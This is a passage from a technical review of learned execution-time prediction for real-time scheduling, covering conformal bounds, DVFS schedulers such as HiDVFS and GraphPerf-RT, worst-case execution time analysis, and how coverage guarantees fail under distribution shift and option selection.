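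The reported speed gains come from the learned scheduler and are not evidence about the shield. On a Fourier transform program on the TX2, HiDVFS averaged 4.16 s over the last ten training rounds, while GearDVFS, an earlier learned scheduler, averaged 11.79 s. HiDVFS also used 32.9% less energy. GearDVFS was designed for interactive tasks on phones, and Pivezhandi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison measures how well each design transfers to their workloads. The closest competitor, a variant with several learned components but no model of the board, averaged 4.98 s. Both it and HiDVFS had standard deviations of about 0.6 s over three training runs, so this lead is uncertain. The reward for clock speed counted only run time, and the trained scheduler chose high clock speeds 81% of the time. It saved energy by finishing sooner, so the experiment provides little evidence about how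 to trade a safety margin against energy.

### When an admitted job slows down another

An option that passes the rule for one job may still make another job late. This happened in HiDVFS's mixed-criticality experiment on the Orin NX, described earlier, where a less important program lowered the clock it shared with an urgent task from 1.98 to 0.12 GHz.

When the less important program ran on the other group of cores, the urgent task took 10.1 ms on average and never more than 10.24 ms over 200 periods, well within its 15.1 ms deadline. The result was the same whether the other program ran at maximum or minimum speed. Pivezhandi and colleagues conclude that the guarantee depends on reserving a whole group of cores.

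This study did not use the shield. Its regression model predicts the response time of only the program that is about to start, so a low clock speed could be acceptable for that program but still slow down others that share the clock. To prevent this, the scheduler would have to check the bounds for all of these programs before changing the clock speed.

### GraphPerf-RT: wide intervals and a misplaced minus sign

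GraphPerf-RT gets its bounds from evidential regression instead of a conformal margin. It represents a program and a board as a graph whose nodes are tasks, cores and memory levels. The links show which tasks wait for others, which core runs each task and which cores share hardware.

The network is good at ranking settings from fastest to slowest. On test data, the rank correlation between its predictions and the actual run times was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.83 for an ordinary neural network without the graph. It was still 0.91 on six programs that Pivezhandi and colleagues had left out of training. A good ranking helps a scheduler choose among admitted options, but the scheduler needs a bound on the actual run time to admit an option in the first place.

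The bounds are the weaker part. The 95% intervals covered 99.9% of cases, the 90% intervals 99.5%, and the 80% intervals 98.1%. An 80% interval should miss one case in five, but these missed about one in fifty. Pivezhandi and colleagues describe the extra width as intentional, for safety. But their procedure also multiplies every predicted spread by a common factor, chosen to bring coverage on validation data as close as possible to 95%. If this step had worked, coverage on similar test data should have been near 95%.

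A training penalty against overconfidence may have made the 95% intervals too wide. They covered only 87.3% of cases without the penalty and 99.9% with the smallest penalty the team tried, at the same prediction accuracy. A conformal correction could have brought coverage to about 95% in either case.

The 95% intervals had an average width of 58.1, but the paper gives no unit. If the unit is seconds, the intervals extend about 29 s on either side of the forecast, for programs that typically take between 0.1 and 10 s. If the unit is that of the logarithmic scale used for training, the intervals are even wider. Either way, an admission rule would reject nearly every program.

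There is also a problem with the way GraphPerf-RT learns to rank settings. One part of its training objective orders them by predicted time minus a multiple of the predicted standard deviation. Pivezhandi and colleagues say that this favours settings with short and confident predictions, but subtracting the uncertainty has the opposite effect. Consider two options for the robot, with a multiple of 1:

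| Prediction | Minus uncertainty | Plus uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 40 ± 1 ms | 39 ms | 41 ms |
| 42 ± 10 ms | 32 ms | 52 ms |

Subtracting the uncertainty ranks the second option first, although it is slower on average and much less certain. If its errors are normally distributed, it misses the 50 ms deadline about 21% of the time, while the 40 ms option almost never does. Subtracting can make sense during training on a test bench, where trying uncertain options provides information. A scheduler meant to avoid late results should add the uncertainty instead.

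The procedure for actual operation does not include the minus sign. In it, the scheduler discards any setting whose epistemic uncertainty or predicted time interval exceeds a limit, then runs the remaining setting with the shortest predicted time. This is an admission rule that minimizes time instead of energy.

### Did the uncertainty gate prevent overheating?

Pivezhandi and colleagues present this uncertainty gate as protection against overheating. On the TX2, they compared four reinforcement-learning methods, two trained with GraphPerf-RT's predictions and two without, over 200 rounds with five random seeds each. They report that none of the four exceeded the 50 °C limit, but neither did the ordinary Linux scheduler they used as a baseline.

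The highest temperature in the experiment was 44.4 °C, more than 5 °C below the limit, so the experiment does not show that the gate prevented any thermal violations. An appendix reports that removing the gate raises the share of unsafe proposals from 3% to 18%, but it includes no table or description of the test. There is also little reason to expect the gate to prevent overheating, because it tests predicted run time, and the network's listed outputs do not include temperature. A better test would start close to the limit, for example in a hot enclosure, and run the same scheduler with and without the gate.

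The experiment gives some support to using the predictions in training. When each core had its own learned component, adding GraphPerf-RT reduced the average run time from 4.97 to 0.97 s. With a single component for the whole board, adding it increased the average from 2.85 to 3.56 s, although the results varied widely between seeds. The headline reduction of 66% compares the best of the four methods (0.97 s) with the single component without predictions (2.85 s). These two methods differ in both the number of components and the use of predictions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the uncertainty estimates.

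The reported energy use is implausible. The best method supposedly used 0.006 J in 0.97 s, or about 6 milliwatts, whereas the HiDVFS measurements on the same type of board, 6.37 kJ over 556 s, correspond to about 11 watts. The 82% energy saving could still be right if all the figures contain the same unit error, but it needs checking.

### Calibrating the decision instead of the interval

A run can exceed its upper bound and still finish on time. If the robot selects the medium speed with a bound of 46 ms and the detector takes 48 ms, the bound has failed but the result arrives on time. A margin that gives 95% coverage may therefore be larger than the robot needs for 95% of its results to be on time.

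Conformal risk control sets the margin from the consequences of the decision. The developers define a loss for each case, such as 1 for a late result and 0 otherwise. They then replay the scheduler on the calibration cases with different margins and keep the smallest one for which

(total loss + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of cases, B is the largest possible loss in one case and α is the average loss they accept. Adding B treats the next case as if it had the worst outcome. For 199 cases and α = 5%, the formula allows nine late results, because (9 + 1)/200 = 5%. If the loss is 1 whenever a run exceeds its bound, the formula allows nine such runs and leads back to the 190th smallest error, the margin from split conformal prediction.

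Suppose the robot's developers have timed the detector on 199 images at all three speeds. Replaying the scheduler gives these counts:

| Margin | Runs above their bound | Late results |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 9 | 3 |
| 8 ms | 15 | 6 |
| 7 ms | 20 | 9 |
| 6 ms | 26 | 13 |

Calibrating for coverage gives a margin of 10 ms, while calibrating for lateness gives 7 ms and lets the robot use slower speeds more often. Calibrating for lateness requires that a larger margin never increases the loss. That holds here if a larger margin never leads to a slower speed and a faster speed never lengthens a run. As with coverage, the result holds on average and assumes that the cases are exchangeable.

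The 7 ms margin is also specific to one deadline and one decision rule, so the developers would have to repeat the replay if they shortened the deadline to 45 ms. The 10 ms margin would keep its 95% coverage, because coverage doesn't depend on the deadline.

*Decision-calibrated prediction sets for robust power system operations* (Stratigakos, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to electricity grids. A grid operator has to decide fifteen minutes ahead how much spare capacity to hold and where, without knowing exactly how much wind and solar power will arrive. Robust optimization finds the cheapest schedule that works for every outcome in a given set. Here, a neural network learns the shape of the set, and a separate calibration step adjusts the set's size until the schedules violate the grid's limits about as often as the operator allows.

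In simulations of two test grids, this method met its reliability targets to within about three percentage points. Calibrating the sets for coverage overshot the targets by more than eleven points and raised operating costs. The schedules often worked for outcomes outside the set, just as the robot's detector can exceed its bound and still be on time. An overshoot of eleven points is possible only for targets below 89%, so the comparison is less informative about a device that needs 99% reliability. A three-point shortfall would also quadruple that device's failure rate, from 1% to 4%.

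Decision-based calibration has a less clear advantage when it corrects the forecasts themselves. *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (Preciado, 2026) studies controllers that choose a plan by predicting its results. In its simplest example, a controller steers a system toward a target position while an unknown disturbance W pushes it away. If z is the distance from the target at which the system would end up without the disturbance, the loss includes the squared distance (z + W)² = z² + 2zW + W². An error in the predicted average of W therefore changes the predicted loss by 2z times that error. When z is zero, the error has no effect on the predicted loss, provided that the predicted average of W² is correct.

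The same weighting can hide a serious bias. Suppose the controller underestimates W by 1 whenever z = 1 and overestimates it by 1 whenever z = −1, and both cases are equally common. The forecast errors average zero, but the actual loss exceeds the predicted loss by 2 in both cases. A check of the average error would miss this bias, but a check that weights each error by 2z would find it.

Preciado compared a correction based on such weights with a generic correction that had the same number of adjustable terms. On synthetic data, the decision-based correction reduced expected cost by 2.6% and the generic one by 3.2%. The generic correction did better in all 200 repetitions of the calibration. Using 100,000 new simulated episodes, he certified that both corrections kept the bias in the predicted value of the chosen plans below a tolerance of 0.04, even if fast starting speeds became more or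 less common within a declared range. He could not certify this for the uncorrected forecasts.

The certificate assumes that the probabilities of outcomes in each situation stay the same and that the controller carries out each plan without revising it. It concerns the average value of plans and does not rank them by their risk of violating a constraint, so it cannot replace an upper bound in the admission rule. For the robot, the two studies tentatively support correcting the run-time forecasts with a generic method and using the count of late results only to set the margin. Neither study involved run-time prediction, so the developers would have to compare the options on their own recordings.

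## How does a 95% bound compare with a worst-case execution time?

A job should exceed a 95% upper bound on its execution time in about one run in 20, but it should never exceed its worst-case execution time (WCET). A controller that decides every 10 ms runs 360,000 jobs an hour. If 5% of them exceed their bounds, that happens 18,000 times an hour. The robot runs its detector every 100 ms, so at the same rate the detector would exceed its bounds 1,800 times an hour.

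Regulators expect a failure that could destroy a large passenger aircraft to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. An exceedance is usually much less serious, but if every exceedance in this controller led to such a failure, the acceptable probability of an exceedance would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per decision.

Conformal prediction cannot reach this rate in practice, because the smallest calibration set that gives a finite bound would need about 3.6 × 10¹⁴ runs. At one run every 10 ms, recording them would take about 114,000 years, and the runs would have to stay exchangeable throughout. Even a far looser target of one exceedance in a billion runs needs about a billion recordings. *Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation* (Toba, Yano and Azumi, 2025) reports that a million timings of self-driving software took about two weeks of simulation. At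 that pace, a billion would take about 38 years.

Bounds that almost never fail therefore need information beyond recorded errors. Static analysis gets this information from the program and the processor, while probabilistic methods assume a shape for the distribution of long execution times.

### Bounds from analysis and from measurement

Static analysis calculates a WCET without running the program. A tool reads the compiled program and builds a graph of its possible execution paths. Programmers add any information the tool needs, such as the maximum number of times a loop can repeat. The tool then uses a model of the processor to find the longest time for each step, and from these times it finds the slowest path. If a loop repeats at most 100 times and each pass takes at most 200 clock cycles, the loop takes at most 20,000 cycles.

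The calculated worst-case execution time is a true bound if the loop limits and the processor model are correct. But modern processors have caches and other features whose effect on timing depends on what ran before. When the tool can't determine whether a value will be in the cache, it generally has to allow for the slow case.

In an example from *Beyond the Traditional Analyses and Resource Management in Real-Time Systems* (Reghenzani, 2021), the static bound for a small sorting program on a Cortex-A8 processor was almost 12 times the longest of 10,000 measured runs. Reghenzani thinks the longest run was probably close to the true worst case, because the program is so simple, but offers the comparison only as a rough indication.

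Certification still favours static analysis. Under DO-178, the standard for aircraft software, testing alone does not count as verification. Reghenzani concludes that developers need either static analysis or a measurement method they can prove safe.

The simplest measurement method is to run the program many times and take the longest execution time. The result reflects the real behaviour of the hardware, but it equals the WCET only if the worst input and the worst hardware state occurred during the test.

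The choice of test inputs can greatly change the longest execution time measured. The preprint *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher* (Takano, 2026) reports timings for the program that Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving cars, uses to locate a car by matching laser scans to a map. A new scan arrives every 100 ms. On a processor core reserved for the test, the slowest scan from a recorded drive took up to 167 ms. An artificial scan that respected the production settings and input limits took up to 194 ms. Another, which exceeded those limits, took up to 969 ms.

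The slowest recorded scan took at most 133 ms under ordinary Linux scheduling, which was less than on the reserved core. Takano could not identify the cause.

Takano also wrote a version that limits the number of comparisons. It accepts at most 2,000 scan points and compares each with at most 64 map cells in each of at most 31 passes, for a maximum of 3,968,000 comparisons. If a point has more than 64 neighbouring cells, the program keeps the first 64 and marks the result as unreliable. These limits could be combined with an upper bound on the time per operation to give a WCET, but the preprint does not establish such a bound.

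### Extrapolating from the slowest runs

A probabilistic WCET gives a run time together with a small probability of exceeding it. The usual method relies on extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima. Developers divide their measurements into blocks of, say, 20 runs and keep the longest time from each block. They then fit a generalized extreme-value distribution to these maxima:

G(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)).

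G(x) is the probability that the longest run in a block takes no more than x. The parameter μ sets the location of the distribution, σ its spread and ξ the shape of its tail. For most continuous distributions of run times, the maxima of large blocks approach this form.

If ξ is negative, run times have a finite limit, at μ − σ/ξ. If ξ is zero, they have no limit, but very long runs quickly become improbable. If ξ is positive, very long runs remain plausible. In an invented example for the robot, μ is 40 ms and σ is 1 ms:

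| Shape ξ | Time exceeded in 1 block in 100 | Time exceeded in 1 block in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 43.0 ms | 44.9 ms |
| 0 | 44.6 ms | 60.7 ms |
| +0.2 | 47.5 ms | 350 ms |

The developers can check the middle column against a few thousand blocks, but they can't check the last column, whose values depend almost entirely on ξ.

In the sorting example, Reghenzani estimated the run time that would be exceeded with probability 10⁻⁵. This estimate was 1.9 times the longest measured run time and about a sixth of the static bound.

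Basic extreme-value theory assumes that the runs are independent and come from one distribution, although weaker conditions can be enough. The measurements must also represent the inputs and hardware states that occur in operation, and Reghenzani treats this requirement as the main obstacle to certification. Conformal prediction has a similar requirement but makes no assumption about the tail of the distribution. Extreme-value theory's assumption about the tail lets it estimate probabilities far smaller than the data can show directly.

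Takano tested these assumptions by timing each of six inputs 1,000 times in each of three sessions. The run times were not independent, even with identical inputs. The correlation between nearby runs reached 0.74, compared with about 0.03 expected for independent runs. One of the 18 fitted tails also did not match the recorded times. Takano therefore declined to estimate the run time at a probability of 10⁻⁹.

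### Many tails fit the same data

Even if the assumptions hold, a limited sample leaves the parameters uncertain. In *Dealing with uncertainty in pWCET estimations*, Reghenzani, Santinelli and Fornaciari (2020) describe this uncertainty with a "region of acceptance", which contains every combination of μ, σ and ξ that a goodness-of-fit test does not reject. They searched a grid of 64,000 combinations around the best fit, widening the grid until it covered the whole region. They then found the lowest and highest run times that the accepted combinations gave at each probability.

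They applied the method to two tasks from an Airbus application, a memory-intensive program and a program on a graphics chip. For a probability of 10⁻⁹, the estimates were as follows (the paper gives no units):

| Program | Measurements | Lowest | Best fit | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus task 1 | 400,000 | 684,774 | 685,548 | 686,231 |
| Airbus task 2 | 400,000 | 730,491 | 731,439 | 731,425 |
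| Memory-intensive | 5,000 | 60,192 | 68,898 | 1.7 × 10⁴¹ |
| Graphics chip | 50,000 | 14,757 | 15,046 | 15,370 |

The lowest and highest estimates for the first Airbus task differ by only 0.2%. For the second task, the best-fit estimate is above the highest accepted value because the fitting software returned parameters that the test rejected.

For the memory-intensive program, the best fit of 68,898 looks reasonable, but a developer who saw only that number would not know that the same test also accepted tails so heavy that the average run time would be infinite. The test probably had little power to reject such tails because blocks of 20 reduced the 5,000 measurements to only 250 maxima.

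With a finite sample, the region may not contain the true distribution, so its highest curve isn't guaranteed to be safe. Reghenzani and colleagues state that the region always contains the true distribution, but they also note that the test has a set probability of rejecting a valid distribution. When it rejects the true one, the region doesn't contain it. The region also leaves out any error from unrepresentative measurements, which they assume doesn't occur.

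Extreme-value methods also require a choice of block size, or of a threshold above which the tail begins. Toba and colleagues avoid this choice with an inequality that holds for any non-negative, increasing function f:

P(X ≥ b) ≤ E[f(X)] / f(b),

where X is the run time and E is the average. If the average is 40 ms and f(x) = x, the probability of taking 50 ms or more is at most 40/50, or 80%. High powers of x can give much tighter limits, but a few extremely slow runs can then dominate the average. Toba and colleagues instead use powers of the arctangent and hyperbolic tangent, which flatten out for large values.

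They tested these functions on five parts of Autoware. They used 10,000 runs of each part to estimate the run time that would be exceeded with probability 10⁻⁵. The estimates were 1.09 to 1.37 times the reference values, which came from a million observations. At this probability, a reference value depends on only about the ten slowest runs in a million.

The inequality is exact if developers know the true average of f(X), but they have only a sample average. A rare delay that never occurred during measurement doesn't raise the sample average, so the method also depends on representative data.

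### From long runs to missed deadlines

The probability that a job misses its deadline depends on how long it waits for other jobs as well as how long it runs. *Exploring Busy Period for Worst-Case Deadline Failure Probability Analysis* (2025) bounds this probability using busy periods, in which the processor is never idle. If a job misses its deadline, the processor must have been busy from some earlier moment until the deadline. For each possible starting moment, the paper bounds the probability of a busy period that long. This probability is highest when all tasks release their jobs at once, so the analysis can use that case as a bound.

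*Probabilistic Analysis and Scheduling of Real-Time Systems*, by Friebe, points out that long runs also tend to cluster. This matters for the robot, which can tolerate one late result but not several in a row. Suppose 5% of its detector runs are late. If late runs were independent, three consecutive runs would all be late about 4.5 times an hour (a probability of 0.05³ for any three). If each late run instead had a 50% chance of being followed by another, this would happen about 450 times an hour, even though 5% of runs would still be late overall.

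Friebe models dependence between run times with a hidden Markov model. The program moves between a few unobserved states, each with its own distribution of run times, and a slow state can last for several runs. Friebe uses this model to bound the probability of missing a deadline when the program has a reserved share of processor time. The thesis also proposes dismissing some jobs during an overload so that the rest receive a guaranteed amount of computing time before their deadlines.

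### Two budgets for one job

Mixed-criticality scheduling lets a device use both a tight bound and a safe one. A critical job has an optimistic budget, which it should rarely exceed, and a pessimistic budget, which it should never exceed. The scheduler plans normal operation around the optimistic budget, leaving room for less important jobs. If the critical job hasn't finished when that budget runs out, the scheduler delays or drops the less important jobs and lets the critical job continue up to its pessimistic budget.

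At high speed, the robot's detector has a 95% bound of 39 ms. Suppose its WCET at that speed is 48 ms, and the robot also has an optional 8 ms map update to finish before the same 50 ms deadline. Both tasks fit if the detector finishes within its 95% bound (39 + 8 = 47 ms), but not if it takes its full WCET (48 + 8 = 56 ms). So the robot runs the detector first and skips the map update if the detector is still running after 39 ms. At 95% coverage, it skips about 1,800 updates an hour, but the detector still meets every deadline.

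The protection also has to stop less important jobs from slowing a shared clock, as happened in the HiDVFS experiment.

Raising the clock speed can also serve as the protection. Suppose the detector starts at medium speed, which does 80% as much work per millisecond as high speed. After t ms, it has done work that would take 0.8t ms at high speed, so in the worst case 48 − 0.8t ms of work remains. To meet the deadline,

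t + (48 − 0.8t) ≤ 50, so t ≤ 10 ms.

The job may therefore run at medium speed for only the first 10 ms. In that time it does work that would take 8 ms at high speed, and the remaining 40 ms of work at high speed just fits. If changing the clock stops all work for 1 ms, the limit falls to 5 ms.

This guarantee removes most of the energy saving. The 95% bound at medium speed is 46 ms, so the admission rule alone would allow the whole run at that speed. With the guarantee, a typical run that would take 29 ms at high speed spends 10 ms at medium speed and 21 ms at high speed. Tightening the WCET from 48 ms to 44 ms would let the job stay at medium speed for 30 ms. If the WCET were above 50 ms, even high speed could not guarantee the deadline.

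In both designs, a learned bound can set the optimistic budget or the starting speed, while the timer and the WCET provide the guarantee. A poor forecast then wastes energy or loses a map update, but does not cause a missed deadline. The guarantee still fails if 48 ms is not a true upper bound, or if the chip is too hot to run at high speed when the timer expires.

A reliable WCET may be hard to obtain for a neural network on a modern chip. The robot's developers could make it easier to obtain by limiting the detector's work, as Takano did for the scan matcher. Most of the detectors that Liu and colleagues timed took longer when they found more objects. Limiting the number of candidate objects should therefore shorten the slowest runs, but the robot might then overlook a person in a crowd.

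## What makes the promised coverage fail in operation?

A conformal bound keeps its stated coverage only while the next run is exchangeable with the calibration runs. In operation, the inputs change and the errors at one step carry over into the next. The scheduler also picks the option that looks best, and its decisions affect later run times.

### Changed inputs

In an earlier example, the robot's bound failed in 32% of crowded scenes and 2% of the others. Coverage was 95% because only 10% of scenes were crowded. If the robot moves to a building where half the scenes are crowded, the miss rate rises to 0.5 × 32% + 0.5 × 2% = 17%, and coverage falls to 83%, although the model and the margin have not changed.

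Total-variation distance measures the size of such a change as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The share of crowded scenes rises from 10% to 50%, so the distance is 0.4, provided that crowded scenes in the new building resemble those in the old one. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, show that the coverage of split conformal prediction falls by at most this distance. For the robot, this result would guarantee only 55% coverage. The actual coverage is higher, at 83%, because the guarantee must also hold when all the added probability falls on cases where the bound fails.

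Weighted conformal prediction reduces the loss by giving more weight to calibration runs that resemble current conditions. In the version from *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), each calibration run i has a weight between 0 and 1, and the new run has a weight of 1. Dividing each weight by the total gives the run's share, w̃ᵢ. The developers sort the errors and add up the shares, starting from the smallest error, until they reach 95%. The error at that point is the margin. Its coverage is at least

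1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢdᵢ,

where dᵢ is the total-variation distance between the whole sequence of runs and the same sequence with run i and the new run swapped.

Suppose we pick a run at random, choosing run i with probability w̃ᵢ, its share of the weight. The picked run's error is within the margin with probability at least 95%, because runs within the margin hold at least 95% of the weight. If swapping the picked run with the new one doesn't change the distribution, the same 95% bound holds for the new run. Otherwise, swapping run i with the new one can change the probability of a miss by up to dᵢ. Run i therefore contributes at most w̃ᵢdᵢ to the loss of coverage, and adding these terms over all runs gives the sum.

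Suppose 100 of the robot's 199 calibration runs come from the old building and 99 from the new one, and all runs are independent. The distance dᵢ is 0.4 for each old run and 0 for each new one.

| Weight of each old run | Loss of coverage | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 × 0.4 / 200 = 20 points | 75% |
| 0.1 | 10 × 0.4 / 110 = 3.6 points | 91.4% |
| 0 | none | 95% |

A weight of zero gives the best guarantee here but discards half the data, so the margin depends more on which runs the developers happened to record. If the weights of the calibration runs add up to less than 19, a 95% bound is infinite. In practice nobody knows the distances, so developers can use the formula to understand why coverage falls but not to calculate by how much.

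### MPORA: conformal margins inside the Linux kernel

*Uncertainty-Aware Resource Allocation for Multi-Path Programs with In-Kernel Predictions* (Eisenklam, Montenegro and colleagues, 2026) used this method in a working scheduler component. The system, MPORA, divides cache space and memory bandwidth among a processor's cores. Programs on different cores compete for both, and a program's needs depend on its input and how far it has run, so MPORA revises the division every 10 ms.

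It runs as a Linux kernel module, code loaded into the core of the operating system. For each running job, the module reads the number of instructions completed so far and combines it with recent allocations and a few features of the input, such as the number of frames in a video. One model then predicts how many instructions the job will complete in the next interval under each of 19 possible allocations, and another predicts how much time the job still needs.

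Both models are gradient-boosted regression trees. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests to the inputs and returns a number, and training fits each new tree to the remaining errors of the earlier trees. Eisenklam and colleagues used at most 64 trees, each with up to three tests in a row. The models take up 3 to 8 KB, and a typical prediction takes about a microsecond.

The team trained and tested the models on six programs from the SPEC benchmark suite, with 200 inputs each. The programs plan routes, simulate a network, convert XML files, encode video, generate Sudoku puzzles and compress data. Run times ranged from about 20 ms to over 4 s. The team ran every combination of input and allocation ten times, which produced 38,000 recordings per program, and then spliced recordings together to imitate allocations that change during a run. Only 10% of the inputs were used for training, so most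 tests used inputs the models had not seen.

MPORA looks for an allocation under which every job satisfies

predicted remaining time + margins ≤ time left before the deadline.

MPORA uses one margin for errors in the predicted remaining time and another for the job's progress during the next interval, which it also has to predict.

Eisenklam and colleagues argue that the mix of inputs changes in operation but the software doesn't. They therefore give each operating scenario its own margin. A small neural network weights the calibration data for each scenario, favouring errors close to the 90% quantile of a separate sample from that scenario. This happens before deployment, so MPORA only has to store the margins.

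The coverage theorem doesn't strictly apply to MPORA's weights. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) states the theorem for weights fixed in advance, but MPORA's network learns the weights from the calibration errors. The evidence for the method is therefore the coverage the team measured.

### Coverage by operating scenario

Eisenklam and colleagues divided the test inputs for each program into four scenarios. Scenario 3 contained the inputs with the longest runs. With a target of 0.90, the intervals for remaining execution time had the following coverage:

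| Program | Scenario 0 | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planning (mcf) | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Network simulation (omnetpp) | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| XML conversion (xalancbmk) | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Video encoding (x264) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Sudoku generation (exchange2) | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Compression (xz) | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

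Coverage for the predicted number of instructions ranged from 0.83 to 0.99, which fairly matches the paper's description of coverage as generally close to the target. The description is less accurate for remaining time, which decides whether a job meets its deadline, because 11 of the 24 values are below 0.90. In the scenario with the longest runs, where a scheduler has the least time to spare, the intervals for omnetpp and xalancbmk missed about three times as often as intended. The intervals are two-sided and the paper doesn't separate overestimates from underestimates, so some of these misses may be harmless overestimates.

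An accurate model did not prevent coverage from falling short. The xalancbmk model was the best of the six, explaining 97% of the variation in remaining time, while the x264 model explained only 17%. Yet in scenario 3, the xalancbmk intervals covered 70% of cases and the x264 intervals covered 95%.

Eisenklam and colleagues suspect that a few very long runs create a distance too large for the weights to correct. This can't explain the results for xz, whose coverage was 0.68 in scenario 0 and 0.93 in the scenario with the longest runs. Having few inputs may also have contributed. Each scenario had about 45 on average, and the team split its data between learning weights, calibration and testing. The many measurements of each input do little to make up for this because they are similar.

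The team suggests adding another scenario or collecting more calibration data from long runs. It also suggests increasing the accepted miss rate, which must be a slip, because that would shrink the margin and lower coverage further. The team reports no results for an unweighted margin, so the table doesn't show whether the weights helped.

Coverage could be worse in operation because MPORA depends on identifying which scenario applies. The team assigned inputs to scenarios by the total number of instructions they needed, which a device can count only after the job finishes. The device would have to infer the scenario from something it can observe earlier, and detect inputs that fit none of the scenarios.

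### Errors that build up from step to step

When MPORA plans ahead, it predicts a job's progress over one interval and starts the next prediction from that result. An error in the first prediction therefore gives the second the wrong starting point.

Eisenklam and colleagues bound this effect with Lipschitz constants, which limit how much an output can change when an input changes by one unit. If q is the margin for one step, the possible error in progress after k steps, ρₖ, grows as

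ρₖ₊₁ = L_G(q + ρₖ(1 + L_µ)), starting from ρ₀ = 0.

L_µ describes the prediction model, and L_G describes how the job's state follows from its progress. With invented values of L_G = 1, L_µ = 0.5 and q = 1 million instructions, the possible error is 1 million instructions after one step, 2.5 million after two and 4.75 million after three. MPORA converts this error into time and adds it to the deadline rule as the second margin.

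The probability guarantee also weakens. The deadline margin is certain to be large enough only if every progress prediction and the final time prediction are all within their intervals. In the worst case the misses never coincide, so their probabilities add up. The guarantee after k steps is

1 − δ_time − kδ_progress,

where the two δ are the miss rates for remaining time and for progress. With both at 10%, the rule guarantees 80% after one step, 40% after five and nothing after nine. For omnetpp in scenario 3, the measured miss rates were 32% and 11%, which leaves 57% after one step.

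Even this formula assumes that each prediction misses at its average rate. Conformal prediction guarantees that rate only for a state drawn at random, like the calibration data, and the states within one job are not random draws. If a job starts on an unusual input, every prediction for that job may be too low. Eisenklam and colleagues acknowledge that they apply the margins "heuristically as per-step uncertainty estimates" and have not proved coverage for a whole trajectory (all the steps of one job). They refer to Lindemann and colleagues for the methods such a proof would need.

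Developers can get coverage for a whole trajectory by calibrating on whole trajectories. Suppose the robot's developers record 199 trips of 100 runs each and keep the largest error from each trip. If the trips are exchangeable, the 190th smallest of these errors is a margin that holds for every run of a new trip with 95% probability. This margin will be wider than the 10 ms margin for single runs, and the developers need 19,900 recorded runs to calculate it.

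### Did the margin help MPORA meet deadlines?

Eisenklam and colleagues tested the complete MPORA system on four cores of an Intel Xeon server processor. They generated 20 task sets at each of 16 load levels, the highest nominally enough work for eight cores. They compared MPORA with DNA, an earlier system that also reallocates cache and bandwidth while programs run but assumes that each program always follows the same path. Across all loads, MPORA scheduled three times as many task sets as DNA.

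The gain can't be attributed to the conformal margin, because MPORA also adapts to each input, while DNA uses tables built from the worst-case path, and the study didn't test MPORA without the margin. If no allocation satisfies the deadline rule, MPORA picks the one with the least predicted lateness instead of rejecting the job, so the margin could not cause a job to be refused. The jobs also used the same 200 inputs per program as the rest of the study, so the test included no new kinds of input.

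The experiment does show that a kernel can compute such predictions quickly enough. Each decision took 117 µs on average and 367 µs at most, or 0.29% and 0.92% of the capacity of four cores. Planning two intervals ahead instead of one reduced the number of schedulable task sets, because MPORA had many more combinations to check. The short horizon also limits how far errors can build up.

### Choosing among many options

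A bound that rarely fails for one option can fail often when the scheduler checks many. Suppose none of ten options can meet the deadline, and each passes the check by mistake with an independent probability of 5%. The probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

A scheduler should use its fallback when every option would miss the deadline. If each of 19 such options has an independent 5% chance of wrongly appearing to meet it, there is a 62% chance that at least one does and the scheduler runs a job that will be late. The errors are usually correlated because the options share a model and an input, so the probability may be lower. It stays at 5% if the same error affects every option.

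Even when some options are feasible, the scheduler still favours those whose forecasts are too low. MPORA's guarantee does not cover this effect, because its proofs take the allocation as given, while the system searches for the best one.

The simplest correction is to divide the accepted miss rate by the number of options. With ten options at 0.5% each, the chance of any miss is at most 5%, even if the errors are dependent. The robot has 199 calibration runs, so its margin at 0.5% would be the largest error recorded.

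Errors can also concentrate among the cases a system acts on, as they did earlier among the robot's admitted runs. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) describes this for a classifier that acts only when its prediction set contains just one of two possible answers. A set that contains both can't be wrong, so all the errors fall on the cases where the classifier acts. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites a more extreme example from drug discovery, where more than 30% of the prediction sets that marked a compound as active were wrong, at a stated miss rate of 1%.

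*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a more precise remedy, which computes the margin only from calibration cases that the selection rule would have picked. Jin and Ren extend this to rules that depend on the calibration data. They keep a calibration case only if the rule would have made the same selection had that case been the new one. If the robot's scheduler would have picked the low speed on 40 of the 199 images, the 95% margin for that speed is the 39th smallest of the errors on those 40 images. But if the scheduler then uses the new bound to reject more runs, it makes a further selection that the margin does not account for.

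As noted for Pitot, picking the tightest of several bounds can also lower coverage. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) shows that a lower level of coverage can still be guaranteed if random noise limits how strongly the choice depends on the bounds.

### When the scheduler changes its own data

The calibration runs also reflect how the robot was making decisions when the developers recorded them. If a larger margin makes the robot choose the high clock speed more often, the chip gets hotter and slows itself down at unpredictable moments. The forecasts then get worse, and the robot needs an even larger margin.

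Repeatedly recalculating the margin from new runs settles on a value if each extra millisecond of margin increases the required margin by 0.5 ms. Runs recorded with a 10 ms margin might show that 12 ms is needed, runs recorded with 12 ms that 13 ms is needed, and so on towards 14 ms. If each extra millisecond increases the requirement by 1.2 ms instead, the margin grows from 10 to 12, 14.4 and 17.3 ms and never settles.

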